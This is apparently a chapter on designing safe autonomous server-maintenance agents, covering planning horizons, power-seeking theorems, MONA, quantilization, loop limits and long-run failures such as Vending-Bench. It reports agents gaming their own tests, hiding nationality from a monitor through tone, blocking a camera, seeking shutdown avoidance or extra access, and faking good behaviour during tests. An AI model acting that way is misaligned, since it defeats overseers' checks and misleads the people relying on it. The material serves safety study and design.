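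For the server agent, the written instructions can explain the target, the order of priority and when to give up. They should also include the important rules, even those enforced in code, so that the agent doesn't waste time looking for a way around them. Code should enforce any rule whose violation would do serious damage and is easy to define. The agent's account should have no permission to disable updates, delete backups or access the database, and the hosting provider should refuse requests for a third extra server.

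Some rules are too vague to enforce in code. The company can't write a permission setting that allows considerate repairs but blocks those that disrupt another team's evening, so it has to rely on its instructions and the model's training, and limit the damage a misunderstanding could do.

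## Limiting how far ahead and how hard the agent optimises

Instructions and permissions mostly rule out plans that somebody thought of. A designer can also make the agent less likely to look for extreme plans by limiting how far into the future it counts consequences or how hard it searches for the best plan. These limits don't require a list of bad plans, but they usually reduce performance.

### How far ahead the agent counts

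An agent's planning horizon is how far into the future it counts consequences when it chooses a step. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, designers usually set the horizon with a discount factor, *γ*, between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for *γᵗ* of its value, and the agent learns to maximise the discounted return:

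*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + *γ*³*r*₃ + …

With *γ* at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value, and one fifty steps away for about 0.5%.

With a discount factor of *γ*, an agent that earned one point at every step forever would have a return of 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *γ*). As a rule of thumb, the agent therefore looks about 1/(1 − *γ*) steps ahead, or 10 steps when *γ* is 0.9 and 100 steps when it is 0.99. This is only approximate because the weights fade gradually. When *γ* is 0.99, everything more than 100 steps away still makes up 37% of the total weight, so a large enough distant reward can decide what the agent does now. A fixed cut-off is safer in this respect because it gives no weight to anything beyond a certain step.

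How far ahead an agent plans can determine whether it tries to gain more access than its job requires. Suppose the server agent could take five extra steps now to get administrator rights on every machine, and would then save one step on each later job because it would no longer have to request access. Without discounting, getting the rights saves steps overall only if the agent plans for more than five later jobs. With a discount factor of *δ* per job and no limit on the number of jobs, the later jobs have a total weight of *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so the agent gains from getting the rights only when *δ* is above 5/6, or about 0.83.

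| Discount factor per job | Total weight of later jobs | Net steps saved by getting the rights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 94 |

The company can also remove the incentive without changing the horizon, by making administrator rights expire at the end of each job. The rights then save no steps on later jobs, so even an agent with a very long horizon has no reason to take five steps to get them.

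### Why many goals favour more access

The calculation doesn't depend on what the later jobs are. Administrator rights would help an agent whether it installs updates, deletes old files or copies customer records for a thief. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals, unless designers explicitly counteract them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", Stuart Russell's short version of the thesis.

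Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the thesis for idealised agents. Their model has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them and a reward for being in each state. They study optimal policies, the rules of behaviour that earn the highest possible return. They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible sets of rewards:

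Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the best return the agent can get from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there now, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently switched off has a power of 1/2, because it gets whatever reward that state has. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws.

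Turner and colleagues' theorems are about what "most" reward functions favour. To define "most", they take any set of rewards and reassign them to the states in every possible way. Most reward functions favour an option if it wins in at least as many of these arrangements as it loses.

For example, suppose the server agent can end up in one of four permanent states: switched off, or running in one of three configurations. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 99 running configurations, it would accept shutdown in only 1% of the assignments.

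The shutdown result applies to agents that value distant rewards as much as immediate ones. When *γ* is 0, the agent instead chooses whichever next state has the highest reward. If the rewards are independent and follow the same distribution, a next state with many options beyond it is no more likely to be chosen than one with few. A short horizon therefore removes the general reason to keep options open, although the agent may still do so under particular rewards.

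### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues acknowledge several gaps between their model and real agents. The model assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world and behaves optimally, but real agents usually see only part of it and are rarely optimal. It also gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, although designers try to choose good ones. The theorems also do not establish when an agent that seeks power would take it from people.

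Seeking power isn't always worthwhile, even within the model. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. When rewards are random, the action that leads to less power is optimal twice as often as the other.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems give little support to the fear that AI will disempower humanity. He objects mainly to shuffling an agent's values among outcomes and counting the resulting arrangements. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of outcomes increases the number of arrangements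 that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime. An agent's values come from its training, which the model leaves out.

Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how one models shutdown. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. If real agents would do so, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if agents would recognise that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

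This is a strong objection to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting reward functions, but it doesn't affect the administrator rights example, because that calculation involves one agent with a known goal. A designer only needs to know whether extra access would help her own agent, given its goal, horizon and tools.

Thorstad adds that finding power useful is different from pursuing it by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks language models may have similar scruples. When he told GPT-4o to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. That refusal is weaker evidence, because a model can understand a rule and break it anyway, as many of Lee and colleagues' agents did.

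Trained models also may not pursue reward in the way the theorems assume. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has argued that they don't, and leaves open whether leading models represent being shut down as a bad outcome. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a "kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence, but argues that the idea predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Narrow permissions deny a maintenance agent that chance, which is another reason to keep them narrow.

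*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalising power-seeking whenever developers see it might reward an agent for seeking power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely. It would be better for training to remove the incentive to seek power, so that success doesn't depend on catching every attempt.

### Training the agent one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a way to limit how far ahead an agent optimises, called *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that made it possible, so an agent can learn to set up a cheat in one step and benefit from it several steps later. MONA instead trains the agent to maximise, at each step, only the sum of that step's immediate reward, *rᴵ*, and an overseer's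 rating of how useful the step will be later, *rᴬ*.

The overseer has to judge how useful a step will be without seeing what it led to. Suppose the server agent leaves a server in maintenance mode and then scores well for weeks because the dashboard has stopped counting downtime. Ordinary training would reinforce that decision, but MONA would reinforce it only if the overseer had a reason to approve of it at the time. The overseer doesn't have to know about the dashboard fault to withhold approval, since an unexplained period in maintenance mode doesn't look useful.

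Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, which they built so that an agent could gain by cheating over several steps.

In a programming task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, for example by giving every test the same expected answer. The code passed those tests easily but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.

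In a loan task, the same model had to rewrite an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then use the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers designed the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing English applicants' finances more negatively than Welsh applicants', and the monitor caught almost none of this. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without knowing the applicant's nationality.

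In the third environment, a small grid game, the agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, after which a camera ended the game. The ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that ordinary training led to this cheat in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none. The MONA agent followed the intended solution in 99.9% of its attempts.

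These are good demonstrations that the mechanism works, but the language model tasks had only two steps each. In the programming task, the researchers also told the model to behave like a bad programmer so that training could improve it. A long run on a company's servers would be much harder for an overseer to judge.

The protection also depends on how the overseer produces the ratings. When Farquhar and colleagues based the ratings on how the loan task turned out after a fixed copy of the model finished it, rather than on judgement, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. The ratings now measured outcomes, so the agent could again benefit from a later step. In the grid game, agents trained with poor-quality ratings needed a longer horizon to finish the task, which made cheating more likely.

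MONA reduces performance because the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They developed MONA for future systems whose cheating people may be unable to detect. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think better monitoring should come first.

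It also does not prevent cheats that take a single step. In the programming task, for instance, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Steps therefore have to be small enough for the overseer to evaluate. An engineer can probably judge a command that restarts one service, but not one that runs a thousand-line script the agent has just written.

Heath replaced the perfect ratings in the grid game with a trained classifier. The best version of the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it had probably learned too little either to cheat or to behave as intended. The result therefore doesn't show whether imperfect ratings are safe once an agent is competent.

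A company that buys a finished model can't retrain it this way. But if the company fine-tunes the model on its own records, it can ask engineers to rate each step by whether that step made sense at the time, instead of rewarding whatever led to the lowest recorded downtime.

### Settling for a good enough plan

A designer can limit how hard the agent optimises without changing its planning horizon. The oldest version is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term from the 1950s for accepting any option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. The 99.9% uptime target works like this, because the agent gains nothing from removing the last few minutes of downtime.

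But an extreme plan can be good enough. Turning off every security update would meet the uptime target and takes perhaps two steps. An agent that accepts the first adequate plan, or the shortest one, might well choose it. The target removes the incentive to go further than necessary, but it doesn't restrict how the agent meets it.

A satisficing agent is also more likely to pick a bad plan when its standard is higher. In the earlier example of selection error, one plan in a thousand triggered a dashboard fault that added 100 hours to its score. If the agent picks at random from the plans that score at least three hours, about one in 18 of those plans relies on the fault. If the standard is five hours, about five in six do, because hardly any plans reach five hours without it.

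Jessica Taylor's quantilizer controls this risk by specifying how the agent must choose its actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the problem she wanted to solve. An agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid accidentally causing a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution *D*, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as the company's engineers, would write each plan. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction *q* and picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under *D*. If *q* is 0.01, it picks from the best-scoring 1% of plans the engineers might write.

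Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the guarantee and its proof. The plans that remain had a total probability of *q* under *D*, so the quantilizer has to divide their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to one. No plan's probability *Q*(*a*) can therefore be more than 1/*q* times what it was:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* does and the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all plans gives:

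E*_Q*[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*) = E*_D*[*c*]/*q*

The quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the engineers' plans, or 100 times when *q* is 0.01. If their plans do $20 of hidden damage on average, the quantilizer's will do at most $2,000 on average. A maximiser has no such limit, because it may choose the most damaging plan every time.

In the dashboard example, the limit on probability is exact, since every plan that triggers the fault gets a top score:

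| Fraction kept (*q*) | Chance of choosing a plan that triggers the fault | Expected true value (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

The best *q* here is near 0.01, but the company could work that out only if it knew how common the fault was. A similar guarantee applies to an agent that samples *n* plans from the base distribution and takes the best, because no plan becomes more than *n* times as likely. Limiting how many plans an agent compares is therefore a crude way to get much of the same protection.

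The guarantee is too weak when even a rare mistake is intolerable. Suppose one in 100,000 of the engineers' plans would wipe the customer database. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 could choose such a plan as often as once in 1,000 attempts, which gives up to a 63% chance of wiping the database at least once over 1,000 plans. If the agent quantilizes each step separately, the multiplier compounds, and after three steps a harmful sequence could be a million times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but limits how freely the agent can revise a plan partway through.

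The guarantee can also fail if the score leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose half the engineers' plans include a backup, which does a lot of good that the score leaves out, while the other half have no backup and do an equal amount of hidden harm. These effects cancel out on average across the engineers' plans. But the plans without backups are quicker and score better, so the quantilizer picks only those. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms have no limit, a guarantee is possible only when the agent imitates the demonstrations without selecting among them.

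Quantilizing requires a base distribution the designer can trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it, and raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. A company with years of repair records could use them as the base distribution for ordinary faults, but it would have few examples of the unusual faults it most wants an agent to handle.

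Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its score by leaning forward. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. However, only the robot quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 did much better than imitating the demonstrations. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers did best on a task where the theory gave no guarantee, so the theory is a poor guide to how well the method works in practice.

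Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects making agents optimise less strongly because too much performance is lost on everything the agent does, including the harmless parts of its job. It favours a limited planning horizon more, citing MONA, also from Google DeepMind. The lost performance probably matters less for a job such as clearing disks, where an ordinary engineer's plan is nearly as good as the best possible one.

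### Deciding when to stop thinking

An agent can also limit how long it deliberates. In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treat thinking as an action with costs and benefits. The value of a further computation is the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus the cost of the delay:

value of computation = E[value of the best action after thinking] − value of the current best action − cost of time

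The agent should stop thinking and act when no available computation has positive value. More thinking helps only if it might change what the agent does.

Suppose a server is down and the agent expects repair A to save 60 minutes of downtime. Repair B is equally likely to save 80 minutes or 20, and the logs would show which. If the agent reads the logs, it can choose B when B would save 80 minutes and A otherwise, which saves 70 minutes on average. That is ten minutes more than choosing A without reading them, so the agent should read the logs if that takes less than ten minutes and start repair A immediately if it takes longer. If B could save at most 55 minutes, reading the logs would be useless because the agent would choose A whatever they showed.

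Calculating these values exactly would itself take a lot of computation, so Russell and Wefald use approximations, such as considering only one further computation at a time. A language model agent has to estimate them even more roughly. The designer can set a small thinking budget for routine faults and a larger one for irreversible repairs, where a better choice is worth a longer wait.

This method saves time but offers little protection against a flawed objective. The agent uses its own score to judge the benefit of more thinking, so it will favour searching further if it suspects that doing so might reveal a way to stop the dashboard counting downtime. A fixed limit on deliberation at least prevents the agent from searching longer because it expects to find a cheat.

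Limits on thinking work best with an anytime algorithm, which has a usable answer ready whenever somebody interrupts it and improves that answer if given more time. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in the 1980s. The server agent could start with "leave everything alone and call the engineer" as its answer, then replace it with a restart and later with a more precise repair, as it finds and checks each one. Without this property, an agent may reach its limit halfway through a plan and have no safe action available. Limits on the number of rounds and the cost of a run raise the same problem.

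### The argument for a ban on capable long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell propose in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests of sufficiently capable ones are unlikely to reveal this. According to a database summary of the article, they also call for mandatory reporting.

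An agent that plans far enough ahead and can recognise a test may do better in the long run by behaving well until its release. We would then expect good test results from both safe and dangerous agents. Testing a weaker agent doesn't show that a stronger one is safe either, because the incentive may affect behaviour only once an agent is capable enough to act on it.

Thorstad's objections apply here too, since an agent with an incentive to resist control may not act on it. He argues that political concern about catastrophic AI needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the case from power-seeking isn't strong enough yet. However, his objections don't solve the testing problem. If tests can't distinguish the two kinds of agent, it is hard to see what evidence would show that a particular agent is safe or that a ban is unnecessary.

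The most practical objection to a ban is that long-term planning is useful. A company wants its servers to work next year as well as tonight, and an agent that ignores next year will keep patching a disk that needs replacing. But a long task doesn't always need an agent with a long horizon. The company's engineers could make the yearly plan and give the agent one fault at a time, or an overseer could approve actions based on their expected long-term effects, as in MONA. These arrangements take more of people's time and lose any good plans the engineers wouldn't think of.

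A developer that gives up long-term planning in its agents may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a reason to prefer a law to voluntary promises. A law in one country would still leave developers elsewhere free to build such agents. Controlling the resources needed to build them could help if those resources are scarce and easy to monitor, but it becomes harder as the cost of building a capable agent falls.

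A regulator would also have to decide which systems the law covers. In a game-playing program, the discount factor is a number in the code that an inspector can read. A language model agent usually has no such number when it runs, and a short training horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, models that learn to predict one piece of text at a time still write coherent paragraphs. The user's instructions can also change the horizon, since "fix this disk" and "keep downtime low all year" may lead the same model to plan over very different periods.

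*Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. A regulator can observe these sequences more easily than an agent's planning horizon, but their length doesn't show how far ahead the agent is planning. An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one repair without considering anything beyond it, while another could disable updates in two steps to reach a target months away.

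A designer can instead estimate the agent's horizon from its behaviour. In a simulation, she could tell the server agent to expect two more jobs, then ten, then fifty, and record when it starts using steps to get administrator rights that its current job doesn't need. If it seeks them only when it expects many jobs, it is probably planning for the later ones. If it never seeks them, it may have a short horizon or may have learned to leave permissions alone, and either would be good for the company. But a capable agent that recognised the simulation could hold back for the reason Cohen and colleagues give, so passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it.

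## Making sure the agent stops

An agent with a short planning horizon can still run indefinitely. The server agent, for example, considers only the next restart, so when its health check is broken, it can keep deciding that one more is worth trying. The designer has to make sure such a run ends before it uses up the month's budget or overloads a database.

An agent can fail to finish in four fairly different ways:

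- It can repeat an action. The agent restarts the service, the check fails, and it restarts the service again.
- It can replan without acting. The agent finds a weakness in its plan, rewrites the plan and then finds another weakness. Nothing changes on the server.
- It can retry after errors. A tool or a model call fails and the agent, or the code around it, tries again. This helps if the network dropped out for a second, but not if the password is wrong.
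- It can build on its own mistakes. The agent wrongly concludes that a disk is faulty and treats this as settled from then on. Its commands keep changing, but they are all attempts to fix a healthy disk.

An engineer can spot repeated restarts in a log within seconds, but an agent working from a wrong diagnosis is much harder to catch because it looks busy and even inventive.

### What guarantees an end

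In 1949, Alan Turing described the standard way to prove that a loop ends. The programmer finds a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever, such as a whole number that never goes below zero. If that number starts at 50, the loop can run at most 50 times.

A budget guarantees that the agent stops only if every pass costs at least some minimum amount. If the agent instead spends half its remaining money on each pass, the budget keeps falling, from $8 to $4, $2, $1 and so on, but never reaches zero. The number of items on the agent's to-do list doesn't guarantee a stop either, because the agent may finish one item and add two.

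A step counter in the harness meets both conditions. The harness subtracts one from the counter before each call to the model and makes no more calls once it reaches zero, whatever the model has written.

Most runs should end when the model reports that it is finished, but this rule doesn't guarantee that a run will stop, because nothing about repeating the loop brings that report closer. If the model has a 5% chance of declaring itself finished on each pass, about 8% of runs will still be going after 50 passes, and with the broken health check, the chance of it declaring itself finished may be zero.

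The counter also has to be in the right place. If a command waits forever for somebody to type a password, the harness never gets back to the counter, so each tool call needs its own time limit. A counter inside one part of a loop won't help if another part can reset it. A limit works only if it covers the whole repeating path and doesn't depend on the model's output.

### Missing limits in published code

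In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched published agents for infinite agentic loops. They define these as failures in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers costly actions, or keeps enlarging the agent's stored information, without an effective limit. A feedback path is a route through the program from the result of one step back to another model call, tool call or agent. A loop that usually ends after three passes still counts as infinite if nothing in the code forces it to end.

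Their analyser, IAL-Scan, reads a project's code without running it:

1. It translates the code into a common description of the model calls, tool calls, stored information, exits and limits. Developers usually build agents with ready-made software called frameworks, and the eight that IAL-Scan covers express the same loop in different ways. Often the code contains no visible loop, only a declaration that step A leads to step B and another that B leads to A.
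2. It turns the description into a graph, with arrows showing which step can lead to which.
3. It looks for groups of steps in which every step can reach every other, because the program can go round such a group again and again. It keeps a group if the agent can enter it and it contains agent actions, costly calls or growing stored information. It discards ordinary loops, such as code that fetches one page of results after another.
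4. It works out what controls whether the loop continues, and whether a limit covers that path. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit. Nor does a cap on the turns of an inner agent, if an outer evaluator can keep starting that agent again.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the remaining candidates and removes those that the code shows to be harmless.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. Graph analysis found 340 possible failures, which the language model cut to 74. Two of the researchers checked each one by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six reports were wrong because a limit existed, such as a framework's default setting or a counter outside the loop.

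| Pattern | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error with no limit | 17 |
| Calling tools for as long as the model asks for them | 16 |
| Conversations between agents with no limit on turns | 14 |
| Workflow steps that lead back to each other | 9 |
| Messages that set off the same process again | 7 |
| Agents restarted by a runner, an evaluator or another agent | 5 |

One of the 68 was in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a blueprint for developers. The program asks the model for a reply and carries on if it gets some text or a tool request. If the reply is empty, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" and asks again. This is sensible for an occasional empty reply, but the program doesn't count its attempts, so it keeps asking for as long as the model returns nothing, with a slightly longer prompt each time. A limit of three attempts would fix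 this.

The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those examined, but the real share must be higher. Hou and colleagues looked for missed failures by giving the same search to two other systems based on GPT-5.5, and found seven. They did this only in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so nobody knows how many it missed in the other 6,285. The language model's filtering also varied, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures in three runs on the same 340 candidates.

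A developer could instead ask a coding agent to look for these loops. In the comparison, OpenAI's Codex found 50 of the 68 and raised 140 alerts, but it ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects. The test somewhat favoured IAL-Scan, because IAL-Scan had found all 68 loops itself and Codex had only three minutes per project.

IAL-Scan can't detect a lack of progress that doesn't show in the structure of the code. If the server agent has a limit of 50 turns, the analyser will correctly treat its loop as covered, but the agent can still use all 50 turns on the broken health check. Finding that kind of loop requires watching the agent while it runs.

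### What a long run costs

A loop gets more expensive as it goes on, because the harness sends the whole history back to the model at every turn. Suppose the prompt starts at 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and providers charge for) and grows by 1,000 per turn. Over *n* turns, the model reads this many tokens:

2,000*n* + 1,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, the cost rises like this:

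| Turns | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 230,000 | $0.46 |
| 50 | 1.3 million | $2.65 |
| 100 | 5.2 million | $10.30 |
| 200 | 20.3 million | $40.60 |

Ten times as many turns cost 88 times as much. In practice the increase is often smaller, because many providers charge less for text the model has recently processed, and a harness can shorten the history. If the harness keeps every prompt within 30,000 tokens, 200 turns use about 5.6 million tokens. But an agent stuck in a loop can still cost far more than one that finishes, and it doesn't produce a working server.

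Limits inside other limits multiply. Suppose one engineer allows the server agent 25 turns per run. Another writes the code that calls the model, and it tries each call up to 10 times if it keeps failing. A third adds a program that checks the finished repair and reruns the agent if the repair is unsatisfactory, up to five runs in all. Each limit looks modest, but together they allow 25 × 10 × 5 = 1,250 calls to the model. If the limits of 10 and five don't count the first attempt, the total is 25 × 11 × 6 = 1,650. An agent that delegates to other agents adds another factor.

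The company can avoid this by setting a single limit for the whole job, say 100 calls. Every call from any part of the program counts toward that limit, including retries, and no part can reset the count.

### When to reconsider a plan

A good agent should rarely reach its limit. Whether it does depends partly on how often it reconsiders its plan. It may never get anything done if it reconsiders constantly, or spend an hour on a repair that has become pointless if it never does.

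The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that people form intentions partly because they can't rethink everything at each moment. Once somebody has decided to take the 9:15 train, she stops comparing it with the bus and starts working out how to get to the station. She reconsiders only if something important happens, such as a cancellation. An agent can treat its plan the same way, ignoring alternatives that don't fit it unless a particular kind of event prompts it to reconsider.

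Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff built formal models of such agents in 1991 and described three degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it believes the intention has become impossible. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only as long as it still has the goal behind it.

None of these rules guarantees that a run will end, so the harness still needs a counter. With the broken health check, a blindly committed agent never believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent stops only if it works out that the check can't pass, which it may never do.

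Kinny and Georgeff tested different levels of commitment in 1991, using a simulated grid in which holes appeared and disappeared. The agent scored points by reaching a hole before it vanished, and the grid kept changing while the agent planned. Bold agents finished their whole plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time on planning. When the grid changed quickly, the cautious agents did better because they stopped heading for holes that had gone and noticed new ones.

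A rough calculation shows how the best interval depends on the rate of change. Suppose each step takes a minute, reconsidering takes *c* minutes, and events ruin the plan with a small probability *λ* at each step. An agent that reconsiders every *k* steps spends *c*/*k* minutes per step on it. When something ruins the plan, the agent carries on for about *k*/2 steps before it notices, which wastes about *λk*/2 minutes per step on average. The total is lowest at:

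*k* = √(2*c*/*λ*)

If reconsidering takes two minutes and events ruin a plan about once in 100 steps, the agent should reconsider every 20 steps, or every 10 if events ruin the plan once in 25 steps. Engineers use the same approximation to decide how often a long computation should save its work.

The calculation assumes that the agent can detect a ruined plan only by stopping to reconsider all of it. A designer can often do better by listing the events that should trigger reconsideration. During an update on server A, for example, the harness could prompt the agent to reconsider if server B becomes unhealthy, the update fails or the engineer sends a message. Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that reacted to events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for.

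A ReAct agent tends to be cautious because it can rewrite its plan before every action. Telling it to keep to the plan until a listed event occurs may reduce pointless replanning. The harness can also limit how many times in a row the agent updates its plan without using any other tool.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Reconsidering a plan helps only if the agent judges its situation correctly, and its own history can make that harder. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether language models are more likely to make mistakes after seeing their earlier ones.

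In one experiment, researchers gave models a task that required no planning. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, it was given one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

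This could be because the models cope badly with long prompts or because they copy the pattern of their own errors. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with made-up ones and controlled what share of them were wrong. They then measured how often the model handled turn 100 correctly. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

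When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the prompt mattered. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, stayed nearly perfect. But the large models also became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

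The Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern, or because the reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the prompt. Most leading agents now use reasoning models, so the problem may be smaller than it was. However, keeping a running total is a very simple task. An agent that has misdiagnosed a fault has to rely on its earlier conclusions, and a reasoning model could still reason carefully from a false one.

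Sinha and colleagues also examined records of failed runs on more realistic tasks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop (a shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment, because they come from the researchers' reading of other people's notes on each failure. An agent may also repeat a mistake simply because the task is too hard for it.

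Asking models to check their earlier work didn't solve the problem. It helped Google's Gemma models at first, but the checks made the prompt so long that accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

Removing old turns from the prompt worked better, keeping a non-reasoning model accurate for longer. This suits a running total, because the model needs only the last answer. The server agent needs to remember more, including which repairs it has already tried. If the harness deleted its whole history, the agent might try them all again.

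A reasonable compromise is to start the agent afresh after several failures and give it a short list of the commands already run, their results, and the current state of the server. The harness can compile this list from the log and leave out the agent's theories. "The health check at this address failed after three restarts" is more useful to a fresh run than "the disk is faulty". Even an accurate summary carries some risk, as OpenAI found when an agent writing a fitness document lost its history and began writing scripts to copy email.

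### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, produced the best-known demonstrations of long runs going wrong. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Each task was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, ended its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. A person who did the same job once, for five hours, ended with $844. But Sonnet's results varied enormously between runs, and every model had at least one run that derailed.

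Most of these failures started with the same small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to put the goods in the machine that morning but failed because they hadn't arrived yet. A person would probably have waited until the afternoon, but the agents often invented an explanation and acted on it.

In its shortest run, Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. It then noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and reported a cybercrime to the FBI. Whenever the agent didn't use a tool, the harness sent a message telling it to continue its mission. The agent answered that the business no longer existed, and the exchange went on for hundreds of messages. In another case, a supplier had sent the goods, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, accused it of keeping the money and demanded a refund every day, with deadlines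 that shrank from 30 days to one second.

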